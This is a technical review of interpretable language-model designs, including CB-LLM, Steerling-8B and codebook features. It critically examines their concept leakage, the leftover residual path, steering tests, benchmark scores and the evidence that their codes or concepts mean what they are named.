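### What happens when someone corrects an automatic concept?

If the final layer relies on leaked information, correcting the concepts should make its predictions worse. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with their robot drawings. They trained the label-free model on three automatically produced sets of 12 concepts, and a program then replaced the concept predictions the model was unsure about with the true values. For comparison, the first row shows an ordinary concept bottleneck with accurate labels for a similar list of concepts.

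| Concepts | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Human-style list, true labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Human-style list, labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

The corrections were all true, but with CLIP's labels they left the model barely better than a coin toss. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the models' own scores. This left every yes-or-no answer the same, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The final layer must therefore have been using the exact scores, which any correction overwrites. The researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets. CLIP may label cartoon robots worse than ordinary photographs, so the size of the drop could be unusual.

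Automating the corrections creates other problems. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a language model with a simulated expert, using ordinary bottlenecks with accurate concept labels. Both correctors were right about roughly 80% of the concepts, but the expert achieved 42% of the improvement possible with perfect corrections, and the language model only 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly across the concepts, while the language model could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the correctors' answers about knees, the two results switched places.

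## Can a language model be made to work through named concepts?

A short list of concepts can't determine which token a language model should produce next, because the model selects from tens of thousands at every position in the text. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier makes only one selection per photograph, from 200 species.

Suppose a model scores a text for world news, sport, business and technology, then predicts the next word from those four scores with a linear layer. Each concept has a fixed list of weights, one per word in the vocabulary, so every prediction combines the same four lists. "The striker" and "The striker scored a late" are both clearly about sport. If they get the same scores, the model must give the same next-word probabilities for both, even though a verb is likely after "The striker" and a noun after "a late". Small differences in the scores could encode the missing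 grammar, but the scores would then carry information beyond their named concepts, a problem called leakage.

Classifying a whole text is much easier, because a few dozen concepts may be enough to tell a good restaurant review from a bad one.

### Classifying texts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, adapt the label-free image method to text. They build their classifier, CB-LLM, in five steps:

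1. Ask ChatGPT for concepts that are typical of each class. For restaurant reviews, these include "overpriced" and "amazing flavors".
2. Use a sentence-embedding model to turn each text and each concept into a vector, and take their dot product as the concept's score.
3. Correct the scores using the text's class label. If a score is negative, or the concept came from another class's list, set it to zero.
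4. Train a pretrained language model and a new concept layer so that the layer's activations follow the corrected scores.
5. Replace negative activations with zero and train a sparse linear layer to predict the class.

The table compares CB-LLM with RoBERTa, the same pretrained model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The third row shows results for a bottleneck whose concept labels came from Llama 3, a language model that read each text. Labelling took 8.8 hours per 1,000 texts, so Sun and colleagues did only 1,000 texts per dataset.

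| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without step 3 | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Labels from Llama 3 | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

CB-LLM is within 0.6 points of the ordinary model on all four datasets and slightly ahead on two. In Sun and colleagues' results, CB-LLM without step 3 beats the Llama-labelled bottleneck only on news topics, by 0.4 points, although they say it significantly outperforms that bottleneck.

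The correction in step 3 accounts for most of CB-LLM's success, but it is also the weakest part of the design. "Overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, so every positive review gets a target of zero for it, even one that mentions high prices. Because the targets reveal the class, a network can learn them largely by predicting the class, as with the species lists for birds. CB-LLM's accuracy therefore isn't evidence that "overpriced" measures price.

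Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, which changed the prediction from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews implied "overpriced". This suggests that the concept's unit has something to do with price, but we would also need to know what share of the other negative reviews the judge would have flagged. In the remaining 21%, the unit may have been responding to general displeasure.

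Crowdworkers rated how well each unit's name fitted the texts that activated it most. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the Llama-labelled model. In a direct comparison, workers preferred CB-LLM's explanations in half of their ratings. Sun and colleagues call these tests of faithfulness, but the workers could judge only whether an explanation was plausible. They could not check whether a unit also responded to something its name leaves out.

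### When is a list of concepts complete?

CB-LLM uses between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) argue that a list this long can make predictions hard to understand, and that nothing in CB-LLM's design ensures that the model detects each concept reliably. They look for the smallest list that is sufficient for the task.

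A language model with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run cheaply, tags each training text with topics. Clustering merges near-synonyms, so "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both become "supernatural entities". Each candidate concept's score is its importance to an existing classifier multiplied by how easily a linear rule can detect it in that classifier's embeddings. The concept bottleneck model starts with enough concepts to cover at least 99% of the training texts and adds more in rounds.

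To decide when the list of concepts is complete, Bhan and colleagues train the model both with and without a side channel from the embedding to the label. Once the model without the channel performs at least 95% as well as the model with it, they stop adding concepts and remove the channel. For example, if the model with the channel scores 94%, the concepts alone need to reach 89.3%. They report that their models match the task accuracy of earlier designs while using fewer concepts, and detect those concepts much more accurately.

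Discarding the side channel leaves the finished classifier with no path that bypasses the named concepts. But the stopping rule measures performance, so a model could pass with an incomplete list of concepts if its concept scores leaked the missing information. The side channel is supposed to absorb that information during training, but spare units in earlier image experiments didn't reliably do so.

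### Generating text with a parallel layer

For text generation, Sun and colleagues keep the side channel. They take Llama 3 8B, remove its output layer, and feed its final hidden vector into two layers side by side. One has a unit for each named concept, with negative activations set to zero. The other has unlabelled units for everything else the next word depends on, including grammar. A linear layer reads both and gives each token y the logit

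logit(y) = Σⱼ wᵧⱼ aⱼ + Σₘ vᵧₘ bₘ,

where the aⱼ are concept activations, the bₘ are unlabelled activations, and w and v are learned weights.

The model could still ignore the concept units and put everything into the unlabelled ones. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled units, while training those units to make the classifier give every concept equal probability. If this works perfectly, the classifier can't predict the concept from the unlabelled units, and the model has to get that information from the concept units.

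The classifier can detect only some kinds of information, though. Suppose two unlabelled units have activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for sport, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for business. If all four patterns are equally common, a linear classifier minimises the usual training loss by giving both topics 50% every time. Let the output weights be (1, 1) for "goal", (−1, −1) for "referee", (1, −1) for "shares" and (−1, 1) for "profit". For the pattern (1, 1), "goal" gets a logit of 2, "referee" gets −2 and the business words get 0. Each of the other patterns likewise gives a different word the highest logit, so the unlabelled units determine the topic even though the classifier detects no information about it.

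Sun and colleagues used the datasets' class labels as concepts, which gave the models between two and fourteen named concepts each. They report three measures:

- **Detection** is how often the most active concept unit matches the text's label.
- **Steering** is how often the model writes about a chosen concept. The experimenters set that concept's activation to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and had a separate classifier label the result.
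- **Perplexity** is how unpredictable the generated text is to the original Llama 3.

| | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, CB-LLM | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Detection, fine-tuned Llama 3 | 96.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Steering, CB-LLM | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Steering, without the opposing classifier | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
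| Perplexity, CB-LLM | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, without the opposing classifier | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned Llama 3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

The opposing classifier gives the named units more influence over the text. Without it, setting the encyclopedia model's concepts worked only 21% of the time. Sun and colleagues describe this version as close to random generation, but that is accurate only for film reviews. Picking evenly at random would succeed 7% of the time on the fourteen kinds of encyclopedia entry and 25% of the time on the four news topics.

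The ordinary model's steering score is entered as "No", although users can steer Llama 3 by asking it to write about a topic such as sport. A comparison with prompting would have shown whether the concept units add any control in practice. An activation of 100 may also be far outside the training range, so the test may not show how the units influence ordinary text.

CB-LLM's text has nearly twice the perplexity of the ordinary model's for Yelp reviews, and slightly lower perplexity for encyclopedia entries. Sun and colleagues consider the differences unimportant because incoherent text can score around 500. However, perplexity usually measures how well a model predicts real text. Here it is measured on text the model generates, and repetitive writing can get a low score.

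The researchers also trained a chatbot with four named units, two for detecting whether a request is harmful and two for making the reply benign or toxic. It detected toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy and followed the chosen setting 91% of the time. But with so few concepts, nearly all of what a model writes has to come from the unlabelled units. For example, a "negative review" unit can help explain why "terrible" is more likely than "wonderful", but not why the review discusses a particular dish.

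### Steerling-8B: over 33,000 named concepts

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, which has far more named concepts, from scratch with the concept module in place. Unlike most language models, it fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, in any order within a block. Madsen and colleagues also trained ordinary next-token models with the same module, so the concept design doesn't depend on this generation method.

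The module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. It splits the final hidden vector h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The supervised part k̂ is a sum of learned vectors for the named concepts, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The discovered part û is a similar sum over roughly 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels. The leftover ε is h − k̂ − û. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts can be active for each token.

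Because the output layer is linear, it splits in the same way. A named concept with activation kᵢ and vector Kᵢ contributes exactly

kᵢ (Kᵢ · Wᵧ)

to the logit of token y, where Wᵧ is that token's output vector. A person can therefore calculate in advance how the logits will change if they alter kᵢ and hold everything else fixed.

The leftover makes this less of a bottleneck than it appears. Substituting its definition gives h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h, so outside training the output layer receives the same vector it would have received without the module. This would be true even if the concept activations were random, so whether the split is informative depends on how training shaped the three parts.

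The original plan was stricter. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a module with k̂ and û but no leftover, and said that "every prediction must go through concepts". Even that design had an unnamed path, because nobody chose the meanings of the discovered concepts in advance.

Three training losses push the model to use the concepts. The first compares the named activations with concept labels, the second trains û to reproduce what the correctly labelled concepts miss, and the third discourages û from duplicating k̂. Training also randomly drops ε, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't rely on it completely.

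### Where the concept labels came from

No one could label over a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built an automatic system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short chunks of text with phrases describing their topic, purpose and tone. Atlas grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 topics, and Guide Labs added just over 100 labels for things like tone and demographic references. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion chunks.

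The labels are noisy. A language model rated each label's relevance to its chunk from 1 to 5, and the smaller model's labels averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a score of 2 as a success, but that score means only that the concept is at least minimally present.

They also tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine annotators saw lists of the words most strongly associated with 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a follow-up with 34 concepts, people rated how well names fit the words, giving Atlas's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

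So the names are reasonable descriptions of the labelled text, but this doesn't show that the trained model's units represent the concepts they're named after. To test that, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens its vector promotes most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text.

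Each label applies to a whole chunk, so training has to turn the model's activations for single tokens into one probability for the chunk:

P(concept in chunk) = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ).

If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928. One token with a high activation is enough for a high score, and the loss doesn't depend on whether it is the right token. An explanation of a single word can therefore be less reliable than the detection score suggests.

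The training schedule may also permit leakage. Early in training, the developers replaced the predicted named part with one built from the true labels, partly to stop the language-modelling loss from pushing extra information into the concept activations. They gradually phased out these replacements so that training would match ordinary use. This removed the protection later in training, although the loss on the concept labels remained.

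### How much of a prediction do the concepts explain?

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a token's logit as

(|k̂·Wᵧ| + |û·Wᵧ|) / (|k̂·Wᵧ| + |û·Wᵧ| + |ε·Wᵧ|).

The average was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning, with the leftover making up the remaining tenth or so. These figures combine named and discovered concepts, so we can't tell how much of a prediction comes from concepts that were named beforehand.

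A small example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", and compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome":

| | Paris | Rome | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "European capitals" (named) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| "Travel writing" (named) | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Discovered concepts | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Leftover | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Logit | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

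Every number in the table is an exact contribution. The concepts contribute 6.5 of the 7.4 logit for "Paris", or 88%, which is close to Steerling-8B's average. "European capitals" contributes by far the most, so a display of the top concepts would list it first.

But "European capitals" does not affect the choice between "Paris" and "Rome". Setting it to zero lowers both logits by 3.6, exactly as predicted, and "Paris" remains about 13 times as likely as "Rome". With the named concepts alone, the model would make "Rome" slightly more likely than "Paris". The information that France's capital is Paris comes entirely from the discovered concepts and the leftover.

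Opposing contributions can make the share even more misleading. If the named part adds 5 to a logit, the discovered part subtracts 5 and the leftover adds 1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91%. But the named and discovered parts cancel out, so the entire net value comes from the leftover.

CB-LLM has the same problem, since its logits are also sums over named and unnamed units. In both models, you can know exactly how much a concept added to a token's logit without knowing why the model chose that token. Reporting how much each part contributed to the logit differences between the chosen token and its main alternatives would be more useful than reporting a share of one logit.

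A post on the forum GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the related objection that training activations to match concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is too strong for Steerling-8B, because its concept activations enter the logit sum. But the table shows how a concept can affect every logit without affecting the decision.

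Guide Labs' statements about the leftover are hard to reconcile. The company calls it a "small correction term" in its software documentation, and says in the release announcement that removing it from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But in the technical report, Madsen and colleagues say they considered training without it and kept it because the loss in capability was too large. Both results could be true, since the benchmarks may not test the capabilities that depend on the leftover.

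### Benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues compare the base model with open models of similar size, all released well before it. The table shows three of their seven benchmarks, the average of all seven, and each model's training compute relative to Steerling-8B's. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense, MMLU tests academic knowledge, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

| Model | Compute | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
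|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | ~2× | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | ~2× | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | ~2× | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | ~4× | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | ~5× | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | ~16× | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

The claim that Steerling-8B is within roughly 10% of these models holds for their average of 57.8, but two fairly weak models bring that average down. Steerling-8B is 8 to 16 points behind the other four. Madsen and colleagues also say that it beats the models with comparable compute budgets. It does beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA had about the same budget as those two and scores 10 points higher than Steerling-8B. LLaDA is also the model most similar to Steerling-8B, since both generate text by filling in masked tokens.

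After instruction tuning, the gap is wider. Steerling-8B averages 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 54.7 for LLaDA and 55.4 for Llama 3.

The concept module may not be the cause of the low benchmark scores. Madsen and colleagues found that they had masked too much of the text late in pretraining, which hurt MMLU performance, and had included too little maths and code. Training on another 150 billion tokens with a better mixture raised the GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4. In their paired runs, models with the module performed only slightly worse than those without it. The smallest models distort that comparison because the concept list doesn't shrink with the model. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but about 4% in Steerling-8B.

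### Steering and suppressing concepts

Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden state in several transformer layers before the module, although the exact logit sum suggests an easy alternative, changing the concept's activation. The added vector can affect all three parts of the sum, so successful steering is not a direct test of the logit explanation.

Madsen and colleagues evaluated it on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each output two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for the quality of the writing. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either rating is low.

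| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained model, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained model, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the writing was worse. In the pretrained model, about a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the experimenters steered. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such injections in the model's training, so they added short training phases that rewarded the model for responding to them. After this training, steering still only matched the combined score that a plain prompt had achieved on the earlier model.

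Suppressing a concept takes more care, because subtracting its contribution from every logit lowers the logits of tokens it promotes but raises those of tokens it makes less likely. When the developers did this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only from the logits of tokens the concept promotes, and also push the hidden state away from the concept.

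In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs takes a prompt that leads the model to give instructions for making explosives, identifies the concepts behind the answer, and suppresses them while the model is running. This is a good use for named concepts if it works reliably, but one example can't show how often it would fail. Other parts of the hidden state may carry the same knowledge, and the company's measure of overlap between named and discovered concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning, which trains the base model to answer requests.

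## Can a transformer run on discrete codes that people can read?

CB-LLM and Steerling-8B need unnamed activations alongside their named concepts, because no practical list of names covers everything a language model has to represent. Codebooks don't need such a list. They restrict the activations to combinations of learned codes, and people work out afterwards what each code means.

The underlying technique, vector quantization, is an old way of compressing signals. It replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, so a single index can stand for the vector. The best-known neural version, the VQ-VAE (van den Oord et al., 2017), quantizes the hidden state of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) puts similar bottlenecks at every layer of a transformer.

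### How a codebook replaces an activation

Each codebook typically holds 10,000 codes and handles an activation vector a in three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between a and every code cᵢ, which is (a · cᵢ) / (‖a‖ ‖cᵢ‖).
2. Select the k codes with the highest similarity.
3. Discard a and pass on the sum of the selected codes.

In a two-dimensional example with k = 1, the three codes are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (−1, −1).

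| Activation | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.32 | −0.89 | A = (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.64 | −1.00 | A = (1, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.77 | −1.00 | B = (0, 2) |

The first two activations produce the same output even though they are far apart, so the next layer receives the same input for both. The third produces a different output even though it is close to the second. With k = 2, all three would produce A + B = (1, 2), because the sum doesn't depend on how similar each selected code was to the activation.

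A code is either in the sum at full strength or absent, which prevents the kind of leakage in which a concept score of 0.7 means swallow and 0.9 means crow.

It also makes training harder. A small change to (3, 1) leaves the output at exactly (1, 0), so the derivative of the output with respect to the activation is zero. Ordinary training would therefore send no signal through the codebook to the layers that produced the activation. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which computes the output as

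a + sg[q − a],

where q is the quantized vector and sg, short for "stop-gradient", tells the training procedure to treat the bracket as a constant. The value is still q, but the derivative with respect to a is now 1. If the loss would fall with a larger first coordinate in the output, training increases the first coordinate of a, even though a small increase has no immediate effect. This signal is only an approximation, and *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) cites continuing work on its difficulties and on alternatives.

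Tamkin and colleagues start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it with the codebooks in place, minimising

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(a), sg[a]).

L_LM is the usual next-token loss, C(a) is the codebook's output, MSE is the mean squared error, and λ is 1. The second term keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Without it, the codes' lengths could drift, because cosine similarity ignores length and gives (0, 200) the same score as (0, 2). For the activation (3, 1) and code A, this term is (2² + 1²)/2 = 2.5. The stop-gradient lets this term change the code but not the activation.

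Each attention head can have its own codebook, applied just before the head's output is projected into the residual stream. Each feed-forward block can also have one, applied just before the block's output is added to the stream. If every head and block has a codebook, everything the layers add to a token's embedding comes from codes, but if only the heads have them, the feed-forward blocks still add unrestricted vectors.

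Fine-tuning changes the network substantially. When the researchers froze the original weights and trained only the codebooks, next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text fell from about 46% to 31%. The codes therefore describe the fine-tuned network rather than the original. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) instead uses a post-hoc method, fitting a codebook to a model that has already been trained.

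### A test with known states

Checking what a code represents is hard in ordinary text because nobody has a complete list of the text's features. Tamkin and colleagues therefore built an artificial language from 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state can lead to 10 randomly chosen others with equal probability. The model reads a sequence such as 18-00-39 one digit at a time, so it has to combine digits into states, look up which states can follow, and turn its prediction back into digits.

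The transformer had four layers, with 128 neurons in each feed-forward layer's output. The last three of these feed-forward layers had codes for particular states. For example, one code was active on the 0 in "40". Other codes were active on one of the 686 possible combinations of a state and the next digit. A layer with 128 neurons has too few to give each of these features its own neuron.

To compare codes with neurons, the researchers used each state code as a detector for its state. They then found the neuron that best detected the same state, with its threshold set to find the same share of the state's occurrences. On average, the state was present 97.1% of the time when its code was active, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons.

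They also tested whether the codes affect predictions. At a given point in a sequence, they replaced the active state codes with those of a different state and ran the rest of the network. Averaged over 500 random transitions, replacing the codes in the feed-forward layers shifted the predictions almost entirely to those for the new state. Replacing the codes for a state plus a digit had a stronger effect.

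This is good evidence because the code's label predicts a specific result before the intervention. The replacement is also a vector that the network regularly uses, whereas CB-LLM's steering test fixed activations at 100. However, changing the code in only one feed-forward layer had a much smaller effect. The network stores the state in several places, so correcting one code may change very little.

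The models with clean codes were much worse at following the rules. The table shows how often the models followed one state with another that the rules allow. Picking states at random would succeed 10% of the time.

| Codebooks | Active codes (k) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.77% |
| Attention only | 1 | 96.39% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 1 | 63.65% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 4 | 76.32% |
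| Attention and feed-forward | 16 | 91.53% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 128 | 95.82% |

The model with the clean state codes is the one that scored 63.65%, which means it makes an invalid move more than a third of the time, compared with about 3% for the original. Its next-token accuracy hardly changes, from 46.36% to 45.27%, but that is a weak test because even a perfect model has to guess which of the 10 allowed states comes next.

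This evidence doesn't necessarily apply to the better-performing models. The attention-only model has no feed-forward codebooks, which is where the state codes were. The k = 128 model almost matches the original, but each of its feed-forward codebooks adds up as many codes as the layer has neurons. The paper gives no corresponding code-swapping results for the k = 128 model.

Even in the k = 1 model, many codes don't stand for a single state. In the later layers, several states often activate the same code, usually because they have similar predictions for what comes next. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that these layers are switching from identifying the current state to predicting the next one. That seems plausible, but merging states with similar rather than identical successors may also cause some of the invalid moves. Other codes had no pattern the researchers could recognise.

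Most of the 10,000 codes in each codebook went unused. The number active in the evaluation ranged from 11 in the first feed-forward layer to 3,071 in one attention head. This is called codebook collapse, and *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* describes it as a longstanding problem, especially with large codebooks. The straight-through method contributes to it because training doesn't update a code that is never selected. Using a smaller codebook isn't a simple fix, because models that started with fewer codes were less accurate.

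### What the codes cost in ordinary language

Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models. They trained a one-layer model with 21 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The small model's loss rose only slightly, from 1.57 to 1.66, with attention codebooks at k = 8, and stayed at 1.57 with a feed-forward codebook at k = 100. The table shows the results for the larger model. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The last two columns give the number of active codes per layer for each token and the most information those codes could carry. Both are calculated from the model's dimensions, assuming the default of 10,000 codes per codebook.

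| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Active codes per layer | Maximum bits per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 11.1 | – | – |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 15.2 | – | – |
| 410M, attention, k = 8 | 2.74 | 15.5 | 128 | 1,456 |
| 410M, attention, k = 64 | 2.55 | 12.8 | 1,024 | about 8,900 |
| 410M, feed-forward, k = 100 | 3.03 | 20.7 | 100 | 804 |
| 410M, feed-forward, 16 groups, k = 64 | 2.57 | 13.1 | 1,024 | about 8,900 |

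The researchers call the loss in performance modest, but the k = 8 model they use for their interpretability results does slightly worse than an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. It is also much larger, because its 384 attention heads each have 10,000 codes of 64 numbers, which adds about 246 million parameters to the original 410 million.

The codebooks also slow the model down. In the researchers' speed test, a 410-million-parameter codebook model generated text at 31% of the original model's speed, or 49% with a faster way of finding the most similar codes.

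The grouped version gets much closer to the original. It splits each feed-forward output of 1,024 numbers into 16 pieces and gives each piece its own codebook. But with 64 active codes per piece, it uses 1,024 codes to represent 1,024 numbers. A person would have at least as much to read as in the ordinary network, although the codes might be easier to understand than neurons.

### How much can eight codes carry?

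Eight active codes may sound like a short description, but the number of ways to choose 8 codes from 10,000 is

10,000! / (8! × 9,992!) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷.

The base-2 logarithm of this is 91 bits. Tamkin and colleagues compare that with the 16,384 bits in a vector of 1,024 numbers at ordinary 16-bit precision, or 4,096 bits if each number has only 4 bits. For attention codebooks, this comparison understates the capacity, because a vector of that size covers all 16 heads in a layer and each head has its own codebook. The right figure is 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits, which is still a tight limit. But the two versions that come closest to the original model's performance can carry about 8,900 bits, more than twice as much as the vector with 4 bits per number.

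Even the k = 8 model activates too many codes per token for anyone to read them all. With 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 8 codes per head, each token activates 3,072 codes. For comparison, Steerling-8B allows at most 160 active concepts per token, and Srivastava and colleagues recommend about five concepts per class in an image classifier.

With so many possible combinations, codes can also have meanings together that none of them has alone. In an example from Tamkin and colleagues, codes 1 and 2 together represent happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together represent cars. Someone who looked up code 1 alone would find a confusing mixture of texts. The researchers argue that complicated combinations are unlikely because the codebook selects codes by a simple similarity rule. But a deep network computes the activation before that rule applies, and the training loss does not penalise a code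 for having several meanings. They acknowledge that some codes do represent several features, and that larger codebooks may not solve this.

The models with codebooks only on attention also have a large unquantized path, because all 24 feed-forward blocks read and write continuous vectors in the residual stream. Attention is still the only way information moves between positions in a transformer, so whatever the model takes from earlier words has to pass through codes. But the model's later processing of that information at each position remains as hard to read as in an ordinary model.

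### Which codes did people read?

In the Wikipedia model, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months after a preposition, names starting with "B", years in the 2000s and units of area. In the TinyStories model, they found codes for fighting, fire and negative emotions. A code isn't always active on the word you'd expect. For example, a code for fighting may be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information on nearby words and retrieves it later through attention.

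These are selected examples, and we don't know what share of all codes are like them. The researchers say that most codes in their single-layer models had an understandable meaning, but many in the larger models did not. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which proposes a different way to make transformer activations sparse, describes the researchers' evidence for interpretability as primarily qualitative.

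Their main quantitative test on language has the same problem. They picked codes that seemed to have simple meanings, such as "years beginning with 2", and wrote a text-matching rule for each. On average, the codes' precision was over 30% higher than the best matching neurons'. They acknowledge that choosing the codes first could bias the comparison in the codes' favour, but expect the bias to be slight because they searched every neuron for the best match.

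That search doesn't remove the bias. The rules describe features that the researchers already knew some code detected, so the test leaves out features that only a neuron detects well. Single neurons are also a weak baseline. If the network stores features in superposition, individual neurons should do badly even when a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder could find the same features easily.

### Steering with topic codes

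To test whether codes causally affect what language models write, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes active on more than half of the tokens in some passage and kept those that seemed to track a topic. They then forced these codes to be active while the k = 8 models wrote new text. In one version, they replaced only the least similar of a head's eight codes with topic codes. In the other, they replaced all eight with copies of a single topic code. The table shows how often the Wikipedia model's text mentioned each topic.

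| Topic | No steering | Least similar codes replaced | All eight codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Film | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

In the TinyStories model, replacing only the least similar codes raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65%, and mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The topic often appeared many words into the text, where it fitted naturally.

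The topic codes clearly influence what the model writes about. The most impressive figures are harder to interpret because the codebook never selects the same code twice in normal use. Eight copies of one code produce a vector eight times as long as the code itself, and such vectors never occurred in training. The middle column is the fairer test of the codes' normal effect, and it shows fairly small effects for film and song.

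The scoring was also crude. A program counted a text as about football if it contained a word such as "league", "player" or "trophy", and as about video games if it contained "game". A report on a baseball game could therefore count as either. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests only 40 texts per condition. The researchers note that the steered stories are often incoherent, but they report no measure of writing quality or comparison with prompting the model.

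### A less selective test in a game

In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024), Eaton, Balloch and colleagues tested codes without first picking out the interpretable ones. They studied the game-playing agent IRIS on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. IRIS turns each screen image into codes from a list of 512. A decoder reconstructs the image from the codes, and a transformer predicts how the codes will change as the agent acts.

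The researchers recorded 714 episodes of play. For each code the agent used on each screen, they made a Grad-CAM heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most for that code. They cut out the highlighted areas and used an image classifier, ResNet-50, to measure how similar a code's cut-outs were to one another. If a code stood for "water", nearly all its cut-outs should show water.

Most codes were barely more consistent than randomly chosen cut-outs. A few corresponded to recognisable things, such as stone, grass, water or the numbers in the player's inventory, but even these had exceptions. Some codes had several distinct clusters of cut-outs, so they had no single meaning. The training also doesn't ensure that each meaning belongs to only one code.

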